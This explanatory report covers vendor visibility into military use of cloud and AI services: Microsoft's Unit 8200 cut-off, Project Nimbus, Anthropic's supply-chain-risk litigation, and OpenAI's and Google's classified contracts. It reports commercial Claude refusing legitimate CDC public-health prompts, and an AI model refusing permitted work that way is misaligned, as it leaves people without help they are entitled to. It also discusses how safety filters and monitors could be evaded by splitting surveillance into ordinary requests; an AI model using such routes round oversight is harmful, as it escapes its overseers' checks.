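Many Israelis objected to the decision on security grounds. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* warned that blocking the storage of calls could harm national security, since the army listens for people discussing attacks. An opinion piece from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* made the broader case that a compliance team abroad should not be able to switch off a country's intelligence systems. Command systems, border control and air-raid alerts also depend on commercial clouds, and a supplier could interrupt them in the same way. (The Pentagon later made a similar argument against an AI developer's limits on military use.)

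An Israeli security official told the AP that the cut-off had done "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. That weakens the claim of immediate harm, though officials had an obvious reason to play down any loss. The concern about air-raid alerts remains, because a country could not replace them in seven weeks.

Microsoft's reply is based on its contract with the ministry, which accepted the same terms of service as other customers. Those terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith told employees that Microsoft is not a government and, like any company, decides what to sell. On this view, Microsoft declined to store the calls but did not forbid Israel to record them.

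Microsoft has a contractual right to withdraw, but that does not make it a good judge of intelligence work it cannot see. Berger still sees some value in its power to refuse, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and internal checks might not have restrained Unit 8200, which was under pressure to expand its surveillance after failing to foresee the Hamas attack. But he warns that agencies may stop using private suppliers if companies often cut them off. He also asks how many of its products a company should withdraw when it objects to a surveillance programme, since the same programme may run on Windows and Excel.

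### The reported terms of Project Nimbus

Israel had already tried to prevent such a cut-off in another contract. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to government bodies, including the military. Microsoft had lost the tender and dealt with the ministry under separate contracts.

The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, describes leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that include a final version of the contract. The reported terms are unusually favourable to the customer:

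- Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service. If they do, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties.
- Israel may put any data it wants in the cloud and use any service, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.
- If a foreign authority obtains Israeli data and forbids the company to reveal this, the company must send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours.

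The code uses international dialling codes followed by zeros. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1), and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39). A company that could not lawfully reveal even the country would pay 100,000 shekels.

The payments would warn Israel that a court order, such as one under the CLOUD Act, had forced the provider to hand over its data. Such orders are one of the few ways an outsider can reach content that the provider stores but does not read, and the customer may never hear of them. A warning would give Israel a chance to move its remaining data. Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that the arrangement could breach American secrecy orders, and the leaked documents suggest that Israeli officials recognised the possible conflict with US law.

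Neither company would say whether it had ever made such a payment. Google said it was false to imply that it had done anything illegal, and Amazon said it had no process for evading confidentiality orders. The Finance Ministry denied compelling companies to break the law but would not disclose the terms. Google also said that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern Nimbus. The Intercept had reported earlier that Google and Israel agreed on an adjusted set of policies for the project. If so, Google's statement would be accurate but would reveal little about the rules that apply.

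Even under the reported terms, Google and Amazon keep the technical ability to stop a service. They would have to weigh the penalties against any pressure to do so, and an American law or court order could force them to. The Israel Democracy Institute's article argues that a data centre in Israel does not give Israel control if the operator is in California. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reports that most of the AI processing under Nimbus still took place outside Israel in October 2025.

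Amazon told Globes that it has no "visibility into their workloads", meaning it cannot see what its customers run. If the unit's data moved to Amazon under the Nimbus terms, a new press report could still prompt Amazon to examine its billing records, as Microsoft did. But Amazon would risk a penalty if it then disabled the unit's subscriptions.

### What emerged in 2026

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, left the company, and Microsoft temporarily put the office under its French management. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a Globes report that Microsoft had investigated whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. Several other managers reportedly left too. According to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, Microsoft declined to comment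 on the reported investigation.

If the Globes report is right, it offers another explanation for the result of the first review. Staff in Israel may have understood what Unit 8200 was storing without telling their superiors at headquarters.

Microsoft published its final summary in June, after Covington had finished its work. Covington's factual findings were the same as in September. The summary is a few pages long and does not include Covington's full report. It also leaves out how much data the disabled subscriptions held and whether the ministry gave any explanation.

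Microsoft promised five changes, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (5 June 2026). The company will examine national-security contracts more closely before signing them and review its policies when circumstances change, such as when a war begins. It will give employees more guidance on acceptable use, and has opened a channel for reporting concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. Microsoft does not explain what went wrong with clearances, but an employee may need one to work with an intelligence unit and may then be forbidden to tell a manager abroad what the unit is doing.

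These changes depend on what a customer discloses before signing and on what employees are willing and legally able to report. They give Microsoft no new way to see customers' data. People with inside knowledge supplied much of the evidence in this case, but they took it to journalists, so the anonymous channel may prove the most useful of the changes.

The Decoder, again citing Globes, reports that by May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved large parts of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. The ministry was expected to seek a smaller contract with Microsoft at the end of the year, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Microsoft's billing records would then contain much less about the ministry's use of AI.

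## Claude on classified US networks, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft ran the servers and kept records of what the ministry bought, so it could investigate Unit 8200. Anthropic knows less about how the US Defense Department uses its model, Claude, because other companies run Claude on the Department's classified networks. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) had a dispute over what officials could use Claude for. The lawsuits that followed made public an unusually detailed account of how much a developer can see of classified use.

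### The route through Amazon and Palantir

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the August 2026 judgment of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Palantir would offer the model to these agencies through its software, running on Amazon's cloud. In 2024 the Department of War began using Claude in connection with various military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

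The California court found that Anthropic's only role in deployment is to supply the model to the Department or one of its main contractors. Since March 2025 the Department has used the specialised Claude Gov models. Some government users need a different version because the commercial model refuses some of their prompts. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the CDC's work. The court didn't specify what the prompts were about, but a public-health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases.

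After 18 months of vetting, the Department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A clearance lets a company receive classified information that the government chooses to share, but doesn't give it the right to see what officials type into Claude.

### What Anthropic can see

The California court decided the case by *summary judgment*, meaning it ruled without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered. Most of the technical facts come from declarations by two Anthropic executives. The Department offered no evidence against the declarations, although it would have been in a good position to know whether Anthropic had access to its networks.

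Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, software watches for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and customers agree to a usage policy. Training still has an effect on a classified network, because the results are in the model's weights. The other two layers are much weaker there:

- Claude Gov has a limited monitoring safeguard that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the safeguard can't block a request or change how the model behaves.
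- The usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and "does not have direct visibility" into the Department's use.

The risk scores presumably stay with the Department, and an inspector with the right clearance could ask for them. They might show when worrying prompts became more common. But the judgment includes no explanation of what the scores measure, and a system that detects dangerous content could miss surveillance. It might give a low score to a request to sort a million Americans' addresses by religion, yet a high one to a request to summarise a bomb-maker's messages, even if a judge had approved the interception.

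Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the model does not change by itself. Anthropic also cannot update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and cloud providers and the Department test the replacement before officials may use it. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses.

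Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests, which could reveal something about how Claude is used. For example, a complaint that Claude mistranslates a particular dialect of Arabic would suggest that someone is translating that dialect.

### What the Maduro raid revealed

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Press reports in February said that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, and that Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's role. Anthropic denied discussing Claude's use in specific operations with the Department, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. Unnamed sources claimed that Anthropic had "high visibility" into how its model was used.

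The California judgment describes what appears to be the same exchange, though it names neither the raid nor Palantir. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, declared that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The executive made the comment to a company that supplies the Department with operational support software. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or objected on moral or legal grounds. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Department that the company did not object to the use.

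If Anthropic had to ask Palantir what Claude had done, it probably could not look this up itself, which fits the court record better than it fits the claim of high visibility. Both could still be true if the sources meant that Anthropic knew about some uses indirectly. Its staff could have learned of them from meetings with Palantir, the Department's feedback or officials who chose to brief them. The sources may also have been thinking of agencies that used the commercial model on unclassified systems, where Anthropic or its cloud partners can monitor more.

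Anthropic's interests had also changed. Before the lawsuit, claiming high visibility into how the military used Claude would have reassured people who worried that it was breaking the usage policy. In court, Anthropic needed to show that it could not interfere with military operations, and having no view of them helped its case. The court record is still the better evidence, because Anthropic made its claims in formal declarations and its opponent did not dispute them.

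Anthropic might not have learned much even from a full answer by Palantir, because "Claude was used in the raid" could mean that Claude helped choose a landing site or that it summarised Venezuelan newspapers a month earlier.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

By January 2026 the usage policy for the Department had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

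In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and to let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to Anthropic's rivals on 9 January 2026, six days after the raid. His memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every Department contract for AI services, and ASIS International's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* reports that he gave officials 180 days to add it.

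### The Department's case

The Department argues that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or cut off funds, and courts can stop illegal programmes, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own rules, a commander might have to consult several private contracts before using equipment in a way that Congress had allowed.

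Such rules can also be hard to apply in a hurry. An air-defence crew with seconds to respond may have to let a machine fire without waiting for approval, and lawyers could argue for months about whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. He called this an "approval role" in operational decisions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy, but an offer to consider exceptions by telephone would worry a commander in the middle of an operation. (It would also have given Anthropic some of the visibility it lacked, since the Department would have had to explain each exceptional use.)

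The Department also told the appeals court that AI development is opaque and fast-moving, and that this, together with the breakdown of trust, justified excluding Anthropic, according to MLex, a legal news service. An inspector can read an ordinary program's code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to be sure how it will behave. Testing finds only the faults that appear in the situations tested. The Department therefore has to rely partly on the developer's good faith, which it doubted in Anthropic's case because the company had objected to some of the Department's lawful missions. This argument would have some force even if Anthropic had never done anything wrong.

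Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the Department in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that wants to keep the business while reserving control over lawful military uses, because this leaves the Department uncertain about a tool that missions depend on.

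### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it knew its product better than the customer did. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Language models sometimes misjudge situations in ways their developers did not intend, and the California court found that the risk grows when the models act with little human supervision. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable".

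The argument about surveillance depends more on gaps in the law. Anthropic told the Department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. For example, US agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst could read only a small part of it, but a model could use it to build a profile of everyone in the files. A contract that allows any lawful use would allow this too, unless Congress or a court prohibited it. The Department could fairly answer that fixing the law is Congress's job, but a supplier does not have to help with this surveillance in the meantime.

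Anthropic also denied wanting to run military operations. Amodei wrote in his public statement that the Department makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The two limits had applied for about two years, during which the Department vetted Anthropic and praised Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court, that it has never challenged the Department's right to choose its contractors.

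A contractual limit can be useful even if Anthropic cannot monitor compliance. Microsoft's terms gave it grounds to act against Unit 8200 once journalists had supplied evidence. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a similar report about Claude would give Anthropic no grounds to act unless the surveillance was illegal. Officials who know that a contract prohibits something may also ask a lawyer before they try it.

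The Department accused Anthropic of wanting a veto. That charge is hard to apply to a model already in use, because Anthropic cannot see or stop forbidden uses. It is more plausible for the next model, which Anthropic could train to refuse them.

### Two announcements and two designations

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, the Department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

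The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notices, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

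On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Agencies and contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. The health department told staff on 2 March to identify what depended on it. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work that Anthropic's models had helped produce.

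The Justice Department later narrowed the order's reach. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, government lawyers said one of the two designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national-security system. Code that Claude helped write could therefore stay on a classified network after the model was removed, and it might be hard to identify.

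### The California judgment

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because each law has its own route for appeals.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction and other manipulation |
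| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, blocked the first designation and the two announcements while the case continued. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She concluded that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur.

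The Department had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. It had to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work, but it did not discuss any in its letters. Its regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The four-page assessment was dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result.

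The assessment warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk from model updates. The Department then told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it.

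Lin found this unpersuasive too. The Department tests each model and decides when to install a new one, and it did not claim that its audit of existing Anthropic technology had found any tampering. She noted that many suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update, so the risk was not specific to Anthropic. In her view, the Department had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government in public, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. A simple explanation of how the model works could have corrected the Department's main mistake.

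Her ruling does not require the Department to use Claude, and the Department may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation remained in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

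At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision. In its final brief, Anthropic argued that the Department had "abandoned" part of its original case and that this undermined the whole designation (MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*).

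Katsas and Rao ruled for the Department on 25 September. Their decision depended on the word "manipulate", which appears in § 4713 but not in the definition that Lin applied. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not think the word always implies a bad motive. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulated the product's design and operation by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons.

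The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Katsas wrote that the Department had promptly notified Anthropic and given it a chance to contest the decision. He found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

Henderson dissented. In passages quoted by MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

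Her concern has a practical basis, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any developer could qualify as a risk on the majority's reading. The Department would still have to show that excluding a supplier was necessary for national security and that milder measures were not reasonably available, but judges tend to defer to the Department on such questions.

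### Control without visibility

The two courts described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, while Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both statements can be true if they refer to different times. Before delivering a model's weights, Anthropic can influence what the model refuses, but it cannot alter the delivered copy afterwards.

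Anthropic can have some control over how the Department uses Claude without monitoring that use or knowing anything about it, because it can train Claude to refuse requests. If Claude declines a request on a classified network, the official has to find another way to do the task, and Anthropic never learns of the request.

Training is a poor way to prevent mass surveillance, however, because an agency could divide the work into thousands of ordinary requests, each asking Claude to summarise one person's records. Training Claude to refuse to choose a human target would be easier, because the request often shows how the answer will be used. That refusal would also be more dangerous if it went wrong, and Katsas raised the possibility that a "critical defense system" could "fail to engage".

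The majority had some evidence that restrictions in Claude had stopped government users from completing tasks. The CDC's experience fits that description, but it involved the commercial model, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. If this was the main example, it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves on a classified network.

The judges also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's question about the military operation. Lin treated it as a single comment that led to no action. MeriTalk reports that the D.C. Circuit saw a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, which left the Department unsure what to expect from Claude. If the press accounts are right, Anthropic asked because it could not see what its model had done, and the Department then used the question as evidence that Anthropic might interfere.

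### Use after the ban, and the appeals

The government still dealt with Anthropic while it was defending the ban. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. Lin's judgment cites news reports from about the same time that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one branch of the Department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model a few weeks after headquarters had ordered all of the company's models removed. The NSA's reported deployment, like the reported use of Claude in the Maduro raid, became public through the press.

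On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argued the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. Anthropic also warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

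The government opposed the request on 18 November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government thinks the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court. The Department had also appealed Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Unless the D.C. Circuit reverses itself or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems under § 4713 even if Anthropic's victory in California stands.

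## The classified contracts of OpenAI, Google and others, 2026

The Department began signing up Anthropic's rivals before it banned Claude. xAI, which makes the Grok models, reached an agreement for classified systems a few days before the ban. OpenAI reached one on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, and Google on 27 April. In September, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

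OpenAI claims it can check for itself how the Department uses its model on classified networks, which Anthropic had no way to do.

### The contract papers

The new agreements build on contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Department's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These are Other Transaction Agreements, contracts that fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules. Jack Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, explains that such agreements do not have to be disclosed on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site.

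The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, covers deployment on classified networks. In September the site was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

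All four contracts from 2025 have an information-sharing provision. The companies may receive test data for military uses and briefings on operations and threats, and their engineers take part in simulated exercises with the Department. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about what the military wants from a model without seeing any prompts. But the Department chooses what to put in the briefings, so a developer is unlikely to learn from them about a use that breaks its contract.

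### OpenAI's filters and the cloud

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI says it protects these red lines by delivering its models only through a cloud, running the "safety stack" (the filters and other checks around the model), keeping security-cleared staff involved, and relying on the contract's wording. It also says this arrangement will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

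The alternative to a cloud would be an *edge device*, such as a computer aboard a drone. An edge device may have no network connection, so nobody could check on the model until the drone came back. In a cloud, all requests can pass through one place where software examines them.

But deployment through a cloud does not guarantee that the developer can see the requests. The Department also used Claude through a classified cloud, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the risk scores that the monitoring software recorded. OpenAI's announcement does not name the company that operates its classified cloud. An earlier government product, ChatGPT Gov, can run in Microsoft's Azure, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

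How much OpenAI knows about how its models are used depends on who can read what the filters record. If the network is air-gapped, the filters can't send prompts to OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's cleared staff might read flagged requests inside the network and learn their content and some of their purpose. The Department might instead tell OpenAI only how many requests were flagged. Or the filters might block requests and report only to the Department, which would give OpenAI some control over use but no knowledge of it. All three arrangements would fit the phrase "a safety stack that we run", and OpenAI has not said which it has.

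Even full access to the prompts would not always show how the models are being used. Michael told reporters that service members now use ChatGPT and Grok inside Maven, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. OpenAI's filters would receive only the text that Maven sends them, and that text might not show whether the people in a batch of messages are foreign soldiers or Americans planning a protest.

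Filters are more likely to catch surveillance when it is done on a large scale. A single request to summarise an American's purchases and travel could be part of a background check, but background checks could not explain a million such requests in a week. To notice the pattern, OpenAI would have to store the requests or at least count each type, and it has not said whether it does either.

OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these need a model on the weapon itself. This is reasonable for a drone that has to choose targets after losing its radio link. But a cloud model could pick targets from surveillance images and send the coordinates to a simpler program on the drone. The filters could examine the images and the model's answer, but might have no record of whether an officer checked the coordinates before launch.

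It is odd that the Department would accept OpenAI's control of the filters, because it had told a court that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers, and an update could make them block a request they allowed the day before. Perhaps the Department trusts OpenAI more, or perhaps each update needs the Department's approval. The "System Oversight" section in the version of the contract dated 27 February might explain this, but the government redacted all of it.

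### Cleared staff as observers

OpenAI promises to send engineers with security clearances to help officials use its models, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It doesn't explain that phrase, which could mean that the researchers review flagged requests every day or only give advice when a new model arrives.

Under the contract obtained by The Intercept, the engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region such as the Middle East.

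An engineer who sits beside analysts could learn who is using the model, how much, on what material and, above all, why. Filters are much worse at establishing purpose. But each engineer would know only about the units they work with, and OpenAI has not published how many such engineers there are. The engineers are also there to make the project succeed, and may find it hard to question the officials they depend on for access.

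A cleared OpenAI engineer who sees a forbidden use generally can't describe classified details to colleagues who lack the right clearance, so a few employees could know about it while most of the company's executives do not. Microsoft may have had a similar problem with its Israeli staff. OpenAI has not said whether its cleared employees have a protected way to report a breach to someone at the company who could act on it.

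Executives may be unable to say whether the military used their company's models in a particular strike. The Intercept reports that an American air strike on the first day of the war with Iran killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. If the military had been using ChatGPT, an OpenAI engineer at the command might have known, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might still have had to give the same answer in public.

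### The wording and the change of 2 March

The contract lets the Department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and most of the limits OpenAI first published refer to existing law. The surveillance terms cite the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work. They prohibit "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The contract also prohibits using the models for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws allow it.

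The original text did not clearly prohibit surveillance with data bought from commercial brokers, the loophole that worried Anthropic, because an agency could say that its own rules constrain the monitoring. Critics also called the published wording vague, and The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only snippets, so outsiders could not verify its claims. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose nearly 300% in the days after the announcement, and critics asked why the Pentagon would accept limits it had just refused Anthropic.

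On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording. It bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and says this includes deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is an improvement because it appears to prohibit something the law may allow. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make a breach hard to prove. Intelligence services that monitor foreigners also collect messages Americans send to those foreigners, and an official could say that any surveillance of those Americans was incidental. To show otherwise, OpenAI would need evidence of the official's intent.

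OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit is the easiest to check because it concerns who the user is, so a list of accounts might be enough. The promise isn't in the two clauses that OpenAI quoted, though Altman said such use would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract. The limit would also leave plenty of intelligence work within the contract, since combatant commands have their own intelligence staff.

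The wording on weapons is weaker. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, points out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main safeguard is a Department directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Department could rewrite it.

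OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing weapons, but the clause on human control has no date. Another sentence in the contract may fix the date for all these rules, but OpenAI has not published such a sentence.

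OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department broke the terms. It would first have to know about the breach, and the contract's limits on use do not help it detect one.

### The dispute over refusals

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Department also tried to limit how often OpenAI's models would refuse its requests. One contract document released to The Intercept includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate paper on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted a document with the same version number.

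OpenAI says that the released document was a draft, that the company rejected the clause, and that the final contract does not include it. The Department agrees. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation.

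Both sides could be telling the truth, because a government office can easily send the wrong file. Outsiders can't check while the signed text is unpublished. The document is still good evidence of what the Department wanted three weeks before it banned Anthropic.

A model that rarely refuses requests is not necessarily dangerous. Commercial models refused legitimate requests from the CDC, and intelligence analysts have to ask about bombs and poisons. But if a contract set a numerical limit on refusals, OpenAI might have to remove useful refusals along with mistaken ones to stay within the limit.

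### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google confirmed only that it had amended its Pentagon contract and would provide access to its models through an API, which lets other programs send them requests. An API can connect to models on Google's own servers or to a copy of them inside a sealed network, so this does not show whether Google can see the requests.

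The rest of what is known about Google's terms comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google must help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the contract as giving Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) calls Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's.

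Google might learn something about the Department's use of Gemini from requests to change its filters. If the Department complained that Gemini would not discuss nerve agents, Google would know that someone was asking about them, but not whether the purpose was defence or attack.

Much less is public about xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Warren asked Hegseth how the terms xAI accepted in February differed from later ones, but no available text shows the difference.

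On 1 May the Department announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. The Department later added Oracle. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reported the stated purpose as "lawful operational use". OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had already announced. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven had accepted OpenAI's usage terms, but the reported clause on Google's filters suggests that at least one contract differs.

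A person familiar with one of the agreements, who did not name the company, said it required human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and required that the AI be used in ways consistent with constitutional rights (Newsmax, *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*, 2026).

| Supplier | What it supplies | Control of filters | Supplier's monitoring | Limits on use |
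|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models through a cloud | OpenAI, by its own account | Classifiers and cleared staff; what reaches the company is not published | Domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons, high-stakes decisions |
| Google | Gemini through an API | Google reportedly adjusts them on request | Not published | Reported wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons; no veto |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok | Not published | Not published | Not published beyond lawful use |
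| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Cloud computing and models | Not published | Not published | Not published beyond lawful use |
| Nvidia, Reflection | Open models | Not published | Not published | Not published beyond lawful use |

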